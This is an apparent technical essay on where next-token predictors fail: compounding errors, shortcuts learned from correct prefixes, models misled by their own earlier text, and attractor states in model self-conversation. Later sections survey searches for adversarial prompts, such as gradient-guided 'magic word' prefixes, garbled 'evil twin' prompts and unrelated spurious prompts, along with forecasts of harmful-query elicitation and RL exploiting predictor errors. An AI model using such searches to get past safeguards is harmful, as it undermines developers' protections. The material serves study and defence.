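| Squared distance from the truth | At most 0.0001 | About 0.24 |

Model A is perfect on all but a few texts, but log loss counts its error on those 10,000 times. Model B is very slightly wrong everywhere and has the lower log loss. The squared distance counts each rare text against model A at most once, however many tokens it gets wrong, while model B's small errors add up over every text it writes.

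How much a user would notice depends on the kind of errors model B makes. It could slightly favor "big" over "large", or it could have a small chance at each token of producing something that doesn't follow from the text so far. The distance treats these errors alike. Rohatgi and colleagues acknowledge that the distance may be too pessimistic if the properties we care about in a text have a known structure.

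No method built from separate losses for each token can guarantee an error within a factor smaller than order T of the best model's, where T is the number of tokens. The proof has two limits. It uses models with separate parameters for each position, unlike a transformer. And in the case it constructs, the best model's squared distance is only 2^(−T). For 100 tokens that is about 10⁻³⁰, so an error 100 times as large would still be too small to matter. The theorem rules out a general guarantee, but it doesn't show that a real language model gets worse in proportion to length.

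The training texts contain enough information to avoid this growth. The ρ-estimator, a statistical method, compares candidate models by the probabilities they give to whole texts, and limits how much any one text can count. Its error stays within a constant factor of the best model's at any length. However, it must compare every pair of candidates, which makes it impractical for large classes of models. Rohatgi and colleagues also show, under a standard assumption from cryptography, that for one simple class of models no efficient method can remove almost all of the dependence on length. An efficient method whose errors grow more slowly than T may still exist.

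### Texts that start from other prompts

All these guarantees apply to texts that begin with prompts drawn from the training distribution. The squared distance D² is an average over those prompts, so a set of prompts with total probability d can have an average squared distance as large as D²/d. If D² is 10⁻⁴, that limit exceeds the maximum possible value of 2 for any set that makes up less than one prompt in 20,000. Prompts of probability zero don't affect the average, so it places no limit on their squared distance.

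In the copying task, suppose one model has learned to copy the first bit perfectly and another has learned to copy the last. Starting from a single bit, both write the correct string at any length. But if a user gives them "0001", the first model continues with zeros and the second with ones.

The length-free result therefore shows that a well-trained model will seldom make mistakes, but not that it recovers well from them. A user's unusual prompt can put the model in the position it would be in after a mistake, even if it rarely makes mistakes itself. For example, the taxi models trained on shortest routes rarely made an illegal turn until the researchers forced them off course.

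If a model writes 5,000 sensible words in answer to an ordinary question, it may be good at repairing its errors, or it may not have made any that needed repair. Inserting a deliberate error into the answer and letting the model continue would help to tell which explanation is right.

### A shortcut learned from correct prefixes

In the cases so far, the model has predicted well after correct prefixes, and its errors have come later. Bachmann and Nagarajan argue that training on correct prefixes can also stop a model from learning the right prediction in the first place.

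Their task is to find a path through a graph shaped like a star, with several arms leading out from a centre. In an example that Frydenlund (2024), in *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-star Task for Language Models*, uses to explain the task, the centre is node 4 and the three arms are

- 4 → 8 → 2 → 7
- 4 → 9 → 1 → 3
- 4 → 5 → 10 → 6

The prompt lists the nine connections in random order, as pairs such as "9 1" and "10 6", and then names the start, 4, and the goal, 7. The correct answer is "4 8 2 7".

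The only difficult step is choosing 8. Three connections leave node 4, and nothing next to 4 in the list indicates which one leads to 7. A model can find the right one by working backwards from 7: 7 comes after 2, 2 comes after 8, and 8 comes after 4. Once 8 is in place, the model only has to look for the pair that starts with 8, find "8 2", and then look for the pair that starts with 2.

During training, the model always has the correct earlier nodes, so it can learn to predict 2 and 7 by looking up the next pair, without working out where an arm ends. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading cues from its trainer. In use, the model must produce the 8 itself. A model that has learned only the shortcut picks one of the three arms at random and follows it without error, reaching the wrong end two times out of three.

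The researchers trained a small transformer, a pretrained GPT-2 and a Mamba model on 200,000 graphs until each fitted its training data perfectly. On new graphs of the same shape, accuracy was about 1/d, where d is now the number of arms. When the researchers supplied a random first node, nearly all the models followed that node's arm to its end regardless of the goal. But when the models had to write the path backwards from the goal, even those trained from scratch learned the task, because every step was then a lookup.

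Unlike most of the errors in the earlier sections, this one is common and easy to measure. In the example, a model that spreads its guess evenly over the three arms has a loss of log 3, or 1.10 nats, on the first node of every new graph. The failure appears in held-out loss on test graphs from the same distribution as the training graphs. Gradient descent doesn't find the prediction that would remove this loss, which counts against the premise that training removes whatever raises the loss, even when the prompts are common.

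Bachmann and Nagarajan argue that the shortcut stops the later nodes from helping the model learn to find the path. If the model had to work out the whole path from the prompt alone, the node just before the goal would be the easiest to find, and each node found would lead to the one before it. Once the shortcut predicts the later nodes, only the first node still produces any loss. To predict it correctly, the model has to perform the whole backward search at once, and one wrong step usually makes the answer wrong. If there were ten candidate operations for each of five steps, the model would have to find one combination out of 100,000 with almost no feedback on partial progress.

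To test this, they replaced the correct nodes in the prefix with a meaningless placeholder, so the model had to predict the whole path from the prompt. Most models then failed to fit even the training data. But on some of the easier graphs, the models learned the task and got the first node right on new graphs too. Their predictions of the last nodes improved first, as the explanation implies.

### How far the shortcut explains the failure

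Frydenlund repeated the experiment with small transformers, running each version 11 times. Each arm had five nodes, including the centre. The table shows the share of runs in which the model learned the task.

| Version of the task | 2 arms | 3 arms | 4 arms | 5 arms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Path written backwards | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Only the first node to predict | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
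| Connections in order within each arm | 100% | 36% | 9% | 9% |
| The same, with the goal before the graph | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The third row shows that the model fails even when there are no later nodes to predict with a shortcut, so the shortcut doesn't block the solution just by being present. This result still fits Bachmann and Nagarajan's account, in which the shortcut does harm by leaving the model only the first node to learn from. But it raises the question of why the first node is so hard to learn alone.

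The last two rows suggest that much of the answer lies in how the prompt presents the graph. A standard language model can pass information only forwards through a text. When the goal comes last, the model has to process the whole graph before it reaches the goal, and when the connections are in random order, it also has to reassemble the arms. Frydenlund proved that a transformer of this kind can represent a solution to the original task, but none of the runs produced one.

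Other architectures did learn the task while still training on correct nodes. Frydenlund added training examples that repeated the same graph with different goals, to show the model that the answer depended on the goal. A model whose first half could read the graph in both directions then learned the task in up to 45% of runs. A larger model that could read everything in both directions learned it in at least 91% of runs, regardless of the number of arms. Its training hid a random selection of the path's nodes, so it often had to fill in a node without seeing the one before it.

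Frydenlund concludes that the failure comes from giving correct prefixes to a model that reads only forwards, and doubts that it extends to tasks that don't require rebuilding a graph from shuffled pieces. Bachmann and Nagarajan expect it to be more general. Their example is a novel that introduces a conflict, then a backstory, and then a resolution that depends on the backstory. An author has to plan the backstory before writing the conflict, but a model that reads the finished chapters in order may learn only to produce a resolution that fits what came before. They present this as a conjecture and did not test it.

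Retrying can also overcome some failures of this kind. In the star graph, a program can easily check whether a path ends at the goal, so it could let the model guess until it succeeds, which would take three attempts on average with three arms. Retrying becomes impractical when a task contains many such choices and a mistake shows only at the end. With ten choices in a row and three options each, random guessing gets them all right once in 59,049 attempts on average.

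The model could also write out the backward search before answering, which would turn the hard first step into a series of lookups. To learn this from ordinary text, it would need examples in which people showed their working. Much published writing leaves this out, so the prefix of a finished proof or story can be correct at every token and still omit the steps its author took to find the beginning.

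## Self-generated text read as evidence

A model could predict perfectly after every prefix and still go wrong when it continues its own writing. If seven of the twenty sums on a page of somebody's homework are wrong, the writer is evidently careless, so a good predictor assigns a higher probability to more wrong answers. But if the model wrote the page itself, for a user who wants correct sums, the same prediction means that a few early mistakes make later ones more likely.

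### Mistakes as evidence about the writer

Suppose that 95% of such pages come from careful writers, who get 1% of their sums wrong, and the other 5% come from careless writers, who get 30% wrong. Bayes' rule gives the following predictions for these invented figures.

| Page so far | Probability that the writer is careless | Probability that the next sum is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Blank | 5% | 2.5% |
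| One sum, wrong | 61% | 19% |
| Two sums, both wrong | 98% | 29% |

These are the ideal predictions for this collection of pages. Starting from a blank page, a perfect predictor would write a careless page 5% of the time, as people did, even if it could do every sum as well as a careful writer.

### Observing a text and having produced it

Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021), in *Shaking the foundations*, trace the problem to a confusion between text that a model observes and text that it produces. In their smallest example, one of two boxes contains a prize and the other a frog, and each box is equally likely to hold the prize. An expert knows where the prize is and always opens that box. A model learns from records that show which box the expert chose and what was in it, but not what the expert knew.

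Let θ be the box with the prize and a the box that someone opens. The model has no information about θ, so it picks a box at random. Suppose it picks box 1. If it then treats this choice like one of the expert's, it calculates

P(θ = 1 | a = 1) = (1 × ½) / (1 × ½ + 0 × ½) = 1

It would have been equally certain of a prize in box 2 if it had picked that one. But a random choice carries no information about where the prize is, so the correct calculation is

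P(θ = 1 | do(a = 1)) = P(θ = 1) = ½

As in the earlier vitamin D example, "do" marks an intervention, meaning that something outside the expert's usual process set the value of a. Ortega and colleagues call the false certainty a delusion.

Feedback doesn't always correct this error. In their second example, one of five slot machines pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. An expert who knows the best machine plays it 60% of the time and each of the others 10% of the time. Suppose an imitator tries machine 3 and wins nothing. The loss should cut the odds that machine 3 is best, relative to any other machine, to a third of their previous value. But if the imitator also treats its own choice as the expert's, it multiplies those odds by six, so they double despite the loss. The probability that machine 3 is best then rises from 20% to 33%, when it should fall to about 8%.

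In one simulated run, the imitator played machine 3 in 19 of 20 rounds and won five times, although machine 1 was the best. In another run it also settled on a wrong machine, and in a third it found the right one. When the imitator did not treat its own choices as evidence, it was mostly playing machine 1 by the end of all three runs.

In language, θ stands for whatever a writer knew that the text doesn't show. Someone who writes "Cheeseburgers are on the menu" has usually looked at the menu, but a model can produce the sentence without any such knowledge. Ortega and colleagues imagine a fast-food assistant that keeps returning to cheeseburgers after the user has twice said that the menu has tacos. If the user writes x₁, the model writes x₂ and the user replies x₃, the inference should be

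P(θ | x₁, do(x₂), x₃) ∝ P(θ) · P(x₁ | θ) · P(x₃ | θ, x₁, x₂)

Ordinary prediction also multiplies by P(x₂ | θ, x₁), as though x₂ came from someone who knew θ. For the page of sums, this factor raises the probability of a second mistake from 2.5% to 19%.

When a language model treats its own text as evidence, the resulting bias is small if the user's text already reveals what the writer needs to know, and there is none if no information is hidden. Otherwise the bias remains regardless of the model's size or the amount of training text, because even a complete collection of expert records wouldn't show what the expert would do after someone else's uninformed choice. This argument is theoretical and uses toy simulations, so it doesn't establish how large the effect is in real language models.

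### Early measurements of self-recovery

Some earlier measurements had found surprisingly little harm from having models continue their own text. *Quantifying Exposure Bias for Open-ended Language Generation* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) trained small models on Wikipedia articles and compared how they continued real text, text they had generated, real text with its words shuffled, and random words.

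Continuations scored at most about 1% lower on standard quality measures when they followed the model's own text instead of real text. The difference did not grow as the prefix lengthened from 20 to 60 tokens. Human raters also saw a gap of about 1% in quality, and about 3% in how well the continuation fitted the prefix. Replacing 30% of the prefix with random tokens lowered one score by around 10%. After shuffled text, the models returned to fairly normal prose, and the effect of the shuffling faded as they wrote more. Tianxing He and colleagues call this self-recovery.

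Good prediction could produce the same result. Hardly any Wikipedia articles stay scrambled, so for a model trained on them, a scrambled opening is weak evidence that more scrambling will follow. Several wrong sums on a page are stronger evidence of more wrong sums, because careless writers tend to keep making mistakes.

The scores also measured fluency more than accuracy. He et al. acknowledge that a model that ignored the prefix would pass their test. One fluent continuation of an article about an Air Vice Marshal had him flying Mitsubishi Zero fighters just after the war, which is doubtful.

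### A running sum with planted errors

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) measures models' accuracy directly with a task that has one right answer at every step. The prompt contains a dictionary that assigns a whole number from −99 to 99 to each of 100 common five-letter words. On each turn, the user gives one word, and the model has to add that word's number to a running total and reply with only the new total.

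Nearly all the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models tested got the first turn right almost every time. But even the best, Qwen3-32B, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs. The models could look up numbers and add pairs almost perfectly when these were separate tasks, so most of the difficulty came from keeping track of the total while doing both.

Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the conversation went on. A turn counted as correct if the model added the right amount to its previous total, even if that total was wrong. The fall could come from the length of the conversation or from the mistakes in it. To separate these causes, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the model's earlier replies so that a chosen share of them were wrong, then measured accuracy at turn 100.

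Both the length of the history and the errors in it reduced accuracy. Accuracy at turn 100 was lower than at the start even when the history had no errors, and it fell further as the share of wrong replies rose. Length had less effect on larger models, and those with more than 200 billion parameters (Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B) were almost perfect after an error-free history. But even their accuracy fell steadily as the planted errors increased.

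Sinha and colleagues call this self-conditioning and compare it to learning from examples in a prompt. A model that can learn a task from correct examples can also learn a pattern of errors from wrong ones. The planted totals may even make the task unclear, since they contradict the instructions.

Qwen3's thinking models, which learned through reinforcement learning to reason before they answer, showed no such effect. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed about the same even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues offer two possible explanations:

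- Reinforcement learning may make a model aim at success in the task and weaken its tendency to produce the most likely continuation.
- The chat software removes the reasoning from earlier turns, so the model may work on each new turn more independently.

They add that the reasoning they inspected did not refer back to earlier answers. This is a little puzzling, because a running total requires either the previous total or a new sum of every word so far.

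Other remedies worked less well. Asking ordinary models to reason step by step didn't remove the effect, and asking them to check their previous total gave mixed results. Showing them only the most recent turns helped, but this suits a task where the latest total contains all the information needed.

Sinha and colleagues also read annotated failures from three tests of AI agents and judged that 20% to 48% of them, depending on the test, resembled self-conditioning. These figures are rough, since an agent may repeat a failed action because it cannot find a better one.

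### Carrying an error forward

A model can carry an old error forward without making any new ones. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (Serval, 2026) scored the parts of a task separately to see which fail. Qwen3-8B, with thinking turned off, processed a ledger of 400 records. For each record, it had to write the number of records so far, copy a code and a random token, and add two numbers. If the code had appeared before, it had to report a duplicate instead.

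In 20 runs totalling 8,000 steps, the model never got the count wrong. Its errors in recognising duplicates rose from about 2 per 1,000 steps in the first half to 11 in the second, partly because some duplicates were by then hundreds of records apart. The count was easier than Sinha and colleagues' running sum because it only ever went up by one at a time.

Serval then changed the count in one of the model's replies to ten more than the true value. In all 20 runs, the model kept counting from the wrong number. Every later turn would be correct by Sinha and colleagues' measure, because the model always added one. When a reminder of the true count came before each message, the model returned to it within two steps in all 20 runs.

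A single reminder was less reliable. In another experiment, irrelevant text before every message disrupted the count, and the model received one correct reminder, after its first error. Of the 15 runs that Serval could analyse, eight returned to the right count for at least five steps, but four of those later lost it again. The model often followed its own replies over one correct statement from outside.

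Serval's results also suggest that earlier mistakes, planted or not, aren't the only cause of late errors. Duplicate errors still rose in the second half when he counted only steps with no previous mistake of any kind, though this comparison includes only five late errors on each of two machines.

### Wrong drafts and models that reason

The thinking models aren't immune to every kind of error. In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave 11 reasoning models a problem along with one or two wrong solutions, and told them to check each solution before writing their own. The table shows accuracy on 13 hard problems from a 2025 mathematics competition.

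| Model | No draft | One wrong draft | Two wrong drafts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 94% | 90% | 92% |
| GPT-5 | 88% | 82% | 83% |
| Qwen3-32B | 55% | 31% | 31% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 52% | 19% | 21% |

Accuracy still dropped on most tasks when the prompt stated that the draft was wrong. Cheng and colleagues compared the structure of solutions to a puzzle in which the model must combine four numbers to make 24. Solutions written after a wrong draft resembled the wrong drafts more than solutions written without a draft did. The drafts came from a few open models, so they weren't always the model's own, but the results show that a model can reject a solution and still reuse parts of it. *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* (Wu, Kapur and colleagues, 2025) reports similarly that models often repeated a mistake they had just caught.

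These results make the second explanation for the thinking models more plausible. Reinforcement learning alone evidently doesn't stop a wrong solution from influencing a model that reads it in full, but the thinking models in the running-sum task saw only a list of earlier totals.

Errors within a model's reasoning often do less damage. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) altered one step in correct chains of reasoning and made the model continue from there. The model corrected the error in 27% of cases, reached the right answer without mentioning the error in 45%, and carried it through to a wrong answer in 28%.

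A model's normal accuracy on a problem doesn't always predict its accuracy after earlier mistakes in the conversation. *Pigeonholing* (2026) compared models' accuracy on each problem with and without two such mistakes. The correlation between the two accuracies was 0.73 for Gemini 2.5 Pro but only 0.13 for GPT-4.1, so with the mistakes present, GPT-4.1 did little better on problems it normally solved reliably than on others.

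### Conversations between copies of a model

When two copies of a model talk to each other, almost everything each copy reads is text the model generated. Anthropic described such conversations in its May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4. In 90–100% of them, the copies soon turned to consciousness or their own existence. By 30 turns, most had moved on to cosmic unity and profuse thanks, often with Sanskrit, emoji or silence. Across 200 conversations, the word "consciousness" appeared an average of 96 times per conversation, and one conversation contained 2,725 spiral emoji. Anthropic called this a "spiritual bliss" attractor state and said it had not intentionally trained the model to behave this way.

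The drift took time to develop, and when the copies could end the conversation, they usually did so after about seven turns, before reaching this stage. The drift also appeared when the model had a set task. In about 13% of automated safety tests, some of which asked for harmful behaviour, the model reached the same state within 50 turns.

Later models' conversations end differently. In its April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic compared several generations of models, using 200 conversations for each. The spiritual ending appeared in 32% of Claude Opus 4.1's conversations and in none from the 4.5 generation onwards. Claude Opus 4.6 most often ended by exchanging single emoji, and 55% of Mythos Preview's conversations ended in a coherent but circular discussion of why they couldn't finish.

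*Worldviews in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a different result for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which reached spiritual or symbolic phases in the first half of its conversations, as did models from Google, DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen family. The two results may conflict mainly because the paper counts "symbolic compression" as part of the same state, while Anthropic counts emoji exchanges separately. The endings still clustered by model. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) also found that each model's style intensified. GPT-4o mini's approval turned into loops of mutual praise, and Nemotron's certainty turned into repeated slogans.

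A feedback loop could explain this. A warm message is evidence that the conversation is warm, so the other copy of the model replies with at least as much warmth, and there is no user to change the subject. Tuned models' high confidence in the phrases they use most could strengthen the loop.

### Which effects come from a proxy

The prize-and-frog delusion can occur without a proxy. The model predicts the expert's records perfectly, and the error comes from using those predictions to choose a box.

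Self-conditioning in the running sum is harder to classify. An ideal predictor would also predict more errors after many errors, so much of the effect may be correct prediction used for the wrong purpose. But a proxy such as "be as accurate as the text so far" would lead to almost the same predictions, because most writers are fairly consistent. Nobody has worked out how far an ideal predictor's accuracy would fall at turn 100, so we can't use the experiment to tell the two apart.

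Serval's altered count looks more like a proxy. "Add one to the last number" and "count the records" give the same result on every ledger that has no mistakes, and the model followed the first rule when the results differed. However, he cautions that several mechanisms could produce this behaviour, and the task asked the model to carry the previous number forward.

The best evidence that correct prediction doesn't fully explain why models follow drafts in their context comes from drafts labeled as wrong. A page that calls a solution wrong usually goes on to give a better one, so a good predictor should use the label. A model that still follows the draft may have learned to reuse whatever is in its context, or it may be unable to find another approach after reading a bad one.

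The drift in self-conversation fits neither description well. People's conversations end in many different ways, so an accurate predictor of them wouldn't produce such uniform endings. The differences between generations of Claude suggest that the endings depend on how developers trained each assistant. Tests of finished assistants can't show whether their base models would drift too.

More training on ordinary text can't teach a model to discount its own guesses if every record in that text comes from someone who knew the answer. The model needs feedback on its own output, which reinforcement learning can provide.

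## Searching for prompts on which a predictor fails

Most of the prompts discussed so far came from a test set, a user or the model's own output. Researchers can also search for prompts on which a model predicts badly, by trying many candidates and keeping the worst. Average loss describes a typical prompt, so it is a poor guide to what such a search will find.

### The largest gap among many candidates

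We can measure the gap at a prompt s as KL(p(·|s) ‖ q(·|s)), where p is the ideal prediction and q is the model's. The excess loss on a held-out test, as before, is the average of these gaps weighted by P(s). A search ignores the weights:

result of a search = max over candidates s of gap(s)

A prompt that would appear in web text once in 10³⁰ positions counts as much as a common one, as long as it is among the candidates.

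Suppose that the gaps of N candidates are independent and normally distributed, with standard deviation σ. The largest should be near the level that one candidate in N exceeds. The chance of a gap more than g above the mean falls roughly as exp(−g²/2σ²), so we can set N · exp(−g²/2σ²) = 1 and solve for g:

g ≈ σ · √(2 ln N)

For a million candidates, this approximation gives 5.3σ, slightly above the exact level of 4.8σ. If large gaps are more common than a normal distribution implies, the search finds much larger ones. The table shows the level that one candidate in N exceeds, in standard deviations above the mean.

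| Candidates | Normal | Exponential | Power law (chance of exceeding g falls as 1/g³) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.3 | 3.6 | 3.6 |
| 10,000 | 3.7 | 8.2 | 23 |
| 1 million | 4.8 | 12.8 | 114 |
| 1 billion | 6.0 | 19.7 | 1,153 |

A KL divergence can't be negative, so the gaps can't be exactly normal, and a long upper tail is plausible. But real candidates aren't independent. Prompts that differ by one word usually have similar gaps, so a million of them may give far fewer than a million separate chances of finding a large gap. Measurement error probably also inflates the largest measured gap, so researchers have to test that prompt again on fresh data.

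### What random sampling misses

With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷ strings of ten tokens, so random sampling can cover only a tiny fraction of them. A gradient-guided search uses the model's gradients to estimate which token changes would bring the model's output closer to a chosen target. It tries some of those changes, keeps the best and repeats. It can find strings that random sampling would almost never produce.

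*GenCtrl* (Cheng, Amo Alonso and colleagues, 2026) uses random sampling instead. It estimates which outputs random inputs produce with probability at least p, and treats anything rarer as negligible. If there are B possible outputs, finding all of those above the threshold with confidence 1 − δ takes about log(δ/B)/log(1 − p) inputs. With ten possible outputs, 95% confidence and p = 1%, that is about 530 inputs. If p is one in a billion, it is more than 5 billion. The method can therefore treat an output as negligible even though a guided search would find it.

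### Which outputs a prompt can reach

Bhargava, Looi and colleagues (2023), in *What's the Magic Word?*, measured how far a guided search can change a single prediction by a model such as Falcon-7B. They took passages of 8 to 32 tokens from Wikipedia and searched for up to ten tokens to put in front that would make a chosen token the most probable next one.

| Chosen token | Share of cases in which the search succeeded |
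|---|---|
| The token that really came next | 97% |
| One of the model's 75 most probable tokens | 89% |
| A token of random rank in the whole vocabulary | 46% |

Some of the least probable tokens needed four added tokens or fewer. Among the tokens of random rank that the search reached, a token's original rank was only weakly related to how many added tokens it needed. The true shares could be higher, because a search can miss a prompt that works.

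Bhargava and colleagues also proved a limit on how far added tokens can shift the output of a single attention layer, the part of a transformer that moves information between tokens. If the layer's output without added tokens is too far from the target, no choice of k added tokens can bring it to the target. The maximum distance that k tokens can correct grows in proportion to k. The proof doesn't cover a whole network.

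A prompt can also change the entire next-token distribution, not just the top token. In *Distribution Prompting*, Wang, Zhu and Shi (2025) built random target distributions and searched for five-position prefixes that would make a model output them. In many of their tests, the prefix vectors didn't have to match real tokens, which gives the search more freedom.

The easiest targets were those with very low entropy, where a few tokens have nearly all the probability, and those with very high entropy, which are nearly uniform. Targets in between were hardest. Untrained networks showed the same pattern, so pretraining doesn't explain it. Targets taken from a language model's output were easier than random ones with the same entropy, even when a different model had produced them.

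Searching over prompts can't make a model output every possible distribution. But distributions that put nearly all the probability on a few tokens are among the easiest to produce, and when those tokens are wrong, the model's prediction is far from the correct one.

### Control and error

A reachable output can be a correct prediction. Even a perfect predictor would have many reachable outputs, because a prompt can include a request for a particular word. After "Repeat the word teapot", for example, the model should make "teapot" likely. Some of the prefixes in the Wikipedia experiment may work by making the chosen token a natural continuation, and the success rates don't separate these cases from errors.

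A meaningless string gives a predictor little reason to favour any particular word. Suppose that after such a string the ideal prediction gives "teapot" a probability of 0.0001, but the model gives it 0.9. However the two distributions divide the remaining probability, the gap is at least

0.0001 · log(0.0001/0.9) + 0.9999 · log(0.9999/0.1) ≈ 2.3 nats

If the model gave "teapot" 0.99, the gap would be at least 4.6 nats.

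Control can also fail where it should work. Cheng and colleagues asked three small assistant models for stories with a formality score between 0 and 1, and told them after each attempt how far off they were. Without examples, none of the models could cover the whole range within five turns from at least 90% of the opening contexts. With five examples in the first request, Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B could, but SmolLM3-3B still couldn't. In a test without feedback or examples, a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model missed the requested score by about 0.25 on average, compared with 0.33 for random scores. People rarely ask for formality by number, so this is a slightly unfair test of ordinary requests, but it shows that plain instructions can be an unreliable way to get an output that a model can produce.

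### Garbled strings that work like sensible prompts

In *Prompts have evil twins*, Melamed, McCabe and colleagues (2023) searched for strings that have the same effect as a normal prompt. They sampled 100 responses to each original prompt from Vicuna-7B, an open assistant model, and looked for another prompt that made those responses as probable as possible. For comparison, they asked GPT-4 to guess the prompt from the responses. The table gives the KL divergence over whole responses, in nats, between the original prompt and each replacement.

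| Original prompt | GPT-4's readable guess | Result of the search |
|---|---|---|
| "Describe the star formation process." | 16.3 | 4.4 |
| "Name two ways to aerate soil." | 19.4 | 3.7 |
| "Create a data model for a driver on a car-sharing platform" | 15.9 | 1.6 |

For the first prompt, GPT-4 guessed "What leads to the creation of new stars?" A typical response to the original prompt is about 12 million (e^16.3) times less probable after this guess than after the original prompt itself, but only about 80 times less probable after the garbled string. Over 100 prompts, the search found a better prompt than GPT-4's guess 92% of the time when it started from that guess, and 54% of the time when it started from arbitrary tokens.

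The high figure for the readable question isn't clear evidence of an error, because the question asks for something slightly different and small differences in style add up over a long response. The garbled strings also have some meaning. The one for soil is "Argaacter aerate soil kar két waysierno", and a person who had to respond to it would probably write about ways to aerate soil. These recognizable words may also help explain why the strings often worked on other models. GPT-4, acting as judge, gave the top score to 75 of 100 responses from Gemini Pro and to 36 from Claude 3 Haiku.

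In *Evil twins are not that evil*, Rakotonirina, Kervadec and colleagues (2024) studied how such strings work. For each of 208 continuations that the base model Pythia-6.9B had written for Wikipedia passages, they found a ten-token string that made the model produce the continuation word for word. Most pairs of neighbouring tokens in these strings never occur in the model's training corpus. But the last token of a string and the first word of its continuation tend to form a pair about as common as those in natural text. For example, after a string that contains "autoimmune" and "antibodies" and ends with "they", the model writes "attack the body's own tissues."

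About 20% of the tokens could be removed without effect. Many of the others could be replaced without changing the continuation, and when a token had only a few such replacements, they tended to be close to it in meaning. Some changes had predictable effects. When the researchers replaced "Phoenix" with "Toronto" in one string, the continuation referred to the largest city in Canada instead of the largest city in Arizona. However, shuffling the tokens nearly always ruined the result, even with the last one left in place, so the order of the tokens matters as well as which tokens are present.

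This resembles the earlier finding that small models multiply the cues from the last word and the preceding text. A reader who saw "autoimmune", "antibodies" and "they" might also guess how the sentence continues, so part of the effect is reasonable prediction. The search also required only that each token of the continuation be the most probable one at its position, and the most probable token can still have a low probability. Strings whose effect depends on tokens that wouldn't help a reader guess the continuation are better candidates for real gaps.

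### Readable prompts about something else

In *Spurious Prompts*, Batorski, Pourhadi and colleagues (2026) searched for fluent prompts unrelated to the task. One language model wrote 24 candidates about topics such as tone, ritual or persona, and a filter rejected any containing task-related words. The researchers kept the five that worked best, had the model write 24 variations, and repeated this for three rounds. They chose the winner on validation data and tested it on separate questions, which guards against picking a prompt that did well by chance.

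Some searches were for prompts that produced a particular kind of answer rather than a correct one. The table shows how often two models gave that kind of answer after a direct instruction and after the best unrelated prompt.

| Goal | Qwen3.5-27B, direct | Qwen3.5-27B, unrelated | OLMo-3-7B, direct | OLMo-3-7B, unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Option A, hard science questions | 92% | 99.7% | 71% | 70% |
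| Option A, elementary science questions | 90% | 99.9% | 24% | 74% |
| An even number | 90% | 69% | 78% | 73% |
| A prime number | 66% | 15% | 17% | 15% |
| A number below 10 | 78% | 18% | 40% | 35% |

The results for option A are the most striking, but those prompts hinted at it with themes of coming first. When the researchers replaced those prompts with gibberish, the larger model chose option A on the hard questions only 57% of the time. Even so, a person answering a science question wouldn't take a passage about coming first as an order to choose A every time, so this looks like a real gap. The number tasks provide much less evidence. About half of all whole numbers are even, and the larger model followed direct instructions far better than it followed hints.

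Unrelated prompts could also raise accuracy. Qwen3.5-27B averaged 73% over seven benchmarks with them, 60% with the best of seven standard prompts, and 68% with prompts that another method had tuned to each benchmark. The two smallest models did slightly better with the best standard prompt. On one benchmark, Batorski and colleagues also tried gibberish that kept only the instructions about output format. It worked as well as the fluent prompts, so the prompts' subject matter may have contributed little to these gains.

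### Forecasting the worst of many queries

Ordinary use can reveal the largest gap without anyone deliberately searching for it. If users send a model a billion queries, they in effect test a billion prompts, while the developer may have tested a thousand. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) describes a way to estimate from the small test how the model will behave on the worst query in a larger set.

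For each query, they estimate the probability p that the model's response shows a given unwanted behaviour, and convert it to a score:

ψ = −log(−log p)

Let Q(n) be the score that one query in n exceeds. For many distributions, extreme value theory implies that at the upper end this is close to a straight line against log n:

log(1/n) = a · Q(n) + b

The method fits a and b to the ten highest scores in the test and extends the line. The risk can rise fast as queries increase. Suppose, for example, that one query in 100 has a p of at least e⁻¹⁶, about 1 in 9 million, and one in 1,000 has a p of at least e⁻⁸, about 1 in 3,000. The exponent halves with each tenfold increase in queries, so the line predicts e⁻⁴, or 2%, for the worst of 10,000 queries and e⁻², or 14%, for the worst of 100,000, even though the developer might never have seen the behaviour in a test of 1,000.

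Jones and colleagues tested this on up to 90,000 queries written to obtain information that Claude models should withhold, forecasting from samples of 100 to 1,000. The forecast for the worst query was within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time. They compared the tail method with a baseline that fits a normal distribution to all the scores, much as the calculation at the start of this section did for gaps. The baseline underestimated the worst query 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the tail method, so in this case the middle of the distribution predicted its upper end poorly.

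The method also worked on prompts that weren't attacks. With 100,000 system prompts that assigned a model ordinary jobs and personalities, it forecast the highest probability of a power-seeking or similarly misaligned answer to a multiple-choice question. Its average error was 0.05, compared with 0.12 for the baseline.

These forecasts assume that future queries come from the same distribution as the test queries. A person who adapts to the model's responses, or a gradient-guided search, breaks that assumption and can find prompts on which the model does far worse than on any of a billion prompts sampled at random.

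### Reinforcement learning as the searcher

Reinforcement learning can exploit a predictor's errors without anyone choosing a strange prompt. Developers often start from a predictor and train it to earn reward, with a penalty on its KL divergence from the original. The idea is that an agent that stays close to a model of human writing won't do anything too inhuman. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) gives the best possible policy under such a penalty. If q is the original predictor, r the reward and β the strength of the penalty, it is

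π*(x) ∝ q(x) · exp(r(x)/β)

Suppose a strange reply earns 10β more reward than any ordinary one. The training multiplies its odds by e¹⁰, or about 22,000. If people would write it once in 10¹³ replies and the predictor gives it that probability, the agent will write it about once in 500 million replies. But if the predictor wrongly gives it a probability of 1 in 22,000, the agent will write it about half the time. That error adds less than 0.0001 nats per reply to the predictor's log loss, so pretraining barely penalizes it.

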